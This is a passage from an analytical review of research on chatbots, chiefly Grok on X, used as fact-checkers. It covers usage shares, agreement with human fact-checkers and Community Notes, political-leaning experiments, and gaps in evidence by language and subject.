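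The evidence that GPT-4o helps more than Baidu is much weaker. Its average lead was 4.5 points on older claims and less than one point on newer ones. Baidu was slightly ahead for master's students on older claims and for undergraduates on newer ones, although Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4o consistently outperformed it.

### What people ask Grok

In March 2025, X began letting anyone tag Grok under a post and get a public answer. Over the next six months, the most common message to Grok was "Is this true?", according to the news site Indicator.

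Estimates of how much of Grok's use is fact-checking vary widely. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot with an account on X, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 17.8% of 169,137 prompts from March to May 2025 as verification. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, put the share at 21.7% of 41,735 English conversations from August to November.

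Differing definitions explain some of this, since Mei and colleagues could put a conversation in several categories, whereas Bobek and colleagues gave each prompt only one. Mei and colleagues' figures imply roughly 300,000 answered English requests a week, five or six times the weekly average that Renault and colleagues counted. Use may have grown during 2025, but growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

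Both studies that counted languages found that about half of the prompts were in English. Spanish came second, with 9.3% of prompts in Bobek and colleagues' data and 6% in Mei and colleagues' data. Hindi accounted for 6.3% and 2%, respectively.

Bobek and colleagues found that 38.0% of the prompts they collected concerned politics, 15.6% society and 8.7% health, though a prompt could have more than one topic. These figures include jokes and requests for pictures. Renault and colleagues found that requests to check facts focus mainly on politics, economics and current events.

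The X users who ask for fact-checks are also unrepresentative of X users as a whole. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users prompted Grok just once. Mei and colleagues found that many users wanted support in an argument, so a request to check a post doesn't always mean that the user is unsure about it.

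### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues first compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that a newer version of the study uses 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 (2025) agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

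The raters chose among "true", "false" and "uncertain", and the professionals disagreed with each other nearly as often as with Grok, so the 42% figure should not be read as Grok's rate of false answers. The posts seem hard to rate, or the categories too vague. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven points, so Grok could still be somewhat worse than a typical fact-checker.

The verdict a user gets can depend on the chatbot. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. Versions of Grok that developers access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than its public account on X did. Benchmarks usually test the developer versions, so their scores may overstate the quality of the answers people get on X.

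### When half of the posts are judged true

Wack and Warren studied a 10% sample of English requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They kept 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The share was 49.6% for health and 52.0% for politics.

If Grok's verdicts are right, this figure shows what share of the posts are true, but it doesn't measure Grok's accuracy. Someone who tossed a coin for each post would also call about half of them true, and would be right about half of the time.

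As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search judge the posts behind 600 requests. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, leaving out posts it could not resolve. Let p be the share of verdicts that are "true", and let $a_T$ and $a_F$ be these two rates of agreement. The corrected share of true posts is then

$$p\,a_T + (1-p)(1-a_F)$$

Counting each request separately, p is 46.9%, which gives

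$$0.469 \times 0.842 + 0.531 \times 0.202 \approx 0.502$$

The two models disagreed on 18% of the verdicts, but the estimate changes by only about three points because the disagreements in each direction nearly cancel out. The finding that people often question true posts is therefore more robust than any single verdict, though it still depends on Perplexity, which may make some of the same mistakes as Grok.

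Grok's answers also gave users little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Grok and Community Notes

Grok's verdicts can also be compared with Community Notes, but X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts. The published percentages imply that about 800 posts had both a displayed note and a definite verdict from Grok. Grok called roughly 650 of them false and 152 true, so it agreed with the note about 81% of the time. On 58 of the 152, at least one note accepted the central claim and objected to something else, such as the framing. Grok therefore directly contradicted the notes on about 12% of the 800 posts.

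The same calculation by topic gives agreement on roughly 75 of 94 political posts and 20 of 28 health posts. This is the closest these studies come to comparing domains in real use, but 28 posts are far too few to show that Grok is worse on health.

The comparison will also rarely reveal when Grok wrongly rejects a true post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, none of which X displayed.

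Grok's main advantage is speed. In early 2026 it typically answered within a minute, while the first displayed note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Bobek and colleagues report that requests for verification also precede the first written note by about four hours, but they compare medians for different groups of posts. When Wack and Warren compared times post by post, they found that volunteers had written the first note before the first request in 45.5% of cases. However, X displays a note only after it wins enough support.

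A displayed note probably reaches many more people than a reply from Grok. Half of Grok's replies had 44 or fewer impressions in Bobek and colleagues' data, and half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours in Mei and colleagues' data.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who found that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch, though other changes on X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether it received a note request or a helpful note. That doesn't rule out a general decline, since people could lose interest in writing notes altogether.

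AI programs now write some of the notes. They wrote 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator. Agreement between Grok and a note is becoming weaker evidence, because a language model may have written the note too.

### Chatbots with a political leaning

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether 705 American adults would reject verdicts from a chatbot that didn't share their politics. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1 (2025), one that searched left-leaning news sites and one that searched right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the matching ideology. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated their trust again. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, and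 the 293 in the second chose one.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, labelled false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, labelled false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, labelled true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's judgements moved towards the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. If these effects stayed the same at lower accuracy, a chatbot that was right on about 51% of true headlines would leave average trust in them unchanged. The two chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of true headlines, but the accuracy of a weaker model, or one used in a language it handles badly, could be much closer to 51%.

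Political distance had little effect. It made no difference for false headlines. For true ones in the first study, the estimated effect of each additional step between a participant's politics and the chatbot's, on a seven-point scale, was

$$0.099 - 0.051 \times \text{distance between the participant and the headline}$$

When the headline was four steps from the participant's own politics, each step of distance from the chatbot lowered the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. The effect disappeared at a distance of about two steps.

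He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which probably kept their verdicts similar. A chatbot that gave slanted verdicts might divide people more. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected.

A model's known brand may affect how users react to its fact-checks more than a political leaning they have to infer. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, reactions to Grok's fact-checks differed by party when participants knew which model had written them, but reactions to Perplexity's did not.

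*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines but did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The model labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, as He and colleagues point out. This probably explains much of the contrast with their own, more encouraging results.

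### Accuracy in use by language and subject

The studies differ in what they break down and in whether they check the verdicts at all:

| Study | Language | Subject | Verdicts checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, human study | Chinese only | Seven domains, no separate results | Published fact-checks and official sources |
| Renault and colleagues | English only | Topics of requests | Fact-checkers, 188 posts in the newer version |
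| Bobek and colleagues | Share of prompts per language | Share of prompts and notes per topic | Not checked |
| Mei and colleagues | Share of prompts per language | Types of use, in English only | Not checked |
| Wack and Warren | English search phrases | Share judged true and notes per topic | Perplexity, 600 requests |
| He and colleagues | English only | American politics only | Fact-checks and news agencies |

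None of these studies compares the accuracy of answers to real requests in two languages. About half of the prompts to Grok are in languages other than English, yet all the evidence on how often its answers are right comes from English. Its reply rates are similar. Grok replied to about 64% of English posts that mentioned it and, based on Mei and colleagues' totals, about 61% of those in other languages.

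Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a test of six commercial chatbots that is closer to everyday use. In February 2026, researchers asked each chatbot 2,100 questions about same-day news, in six languages. Many of the chatbots were right more than 90% of the time, but accuracy was lower in Hindi. They also did much worse when a question contained a slightly wrong premise, which is common in misinformation. The researchers wrote the questions and supplied possible answers, so the chatbots may score lower on questions that users ask in their own words.

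CANDY's human study in Chinese shows how people use a model's help on claims that researchers picked, but not which claims they would choose to check. Data from X are a poor substitute because the Chinese government blocks the platform. Logs from chatbots popular in China would be more useful.

Differences between subjects are equally uncertain. Health made up 8.7% of Grok prompts in general. If its share was the same among the 188 posts that fact-checkers rated, only about 16 of them were about health. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within five points takes about 250 rated answers. Comparing English and Chinese in public health, society and politics would therefore take about 1,500, with 250 for each language in each subject. That is eight times as many as in the largest of these comparisons with fact-checkers.
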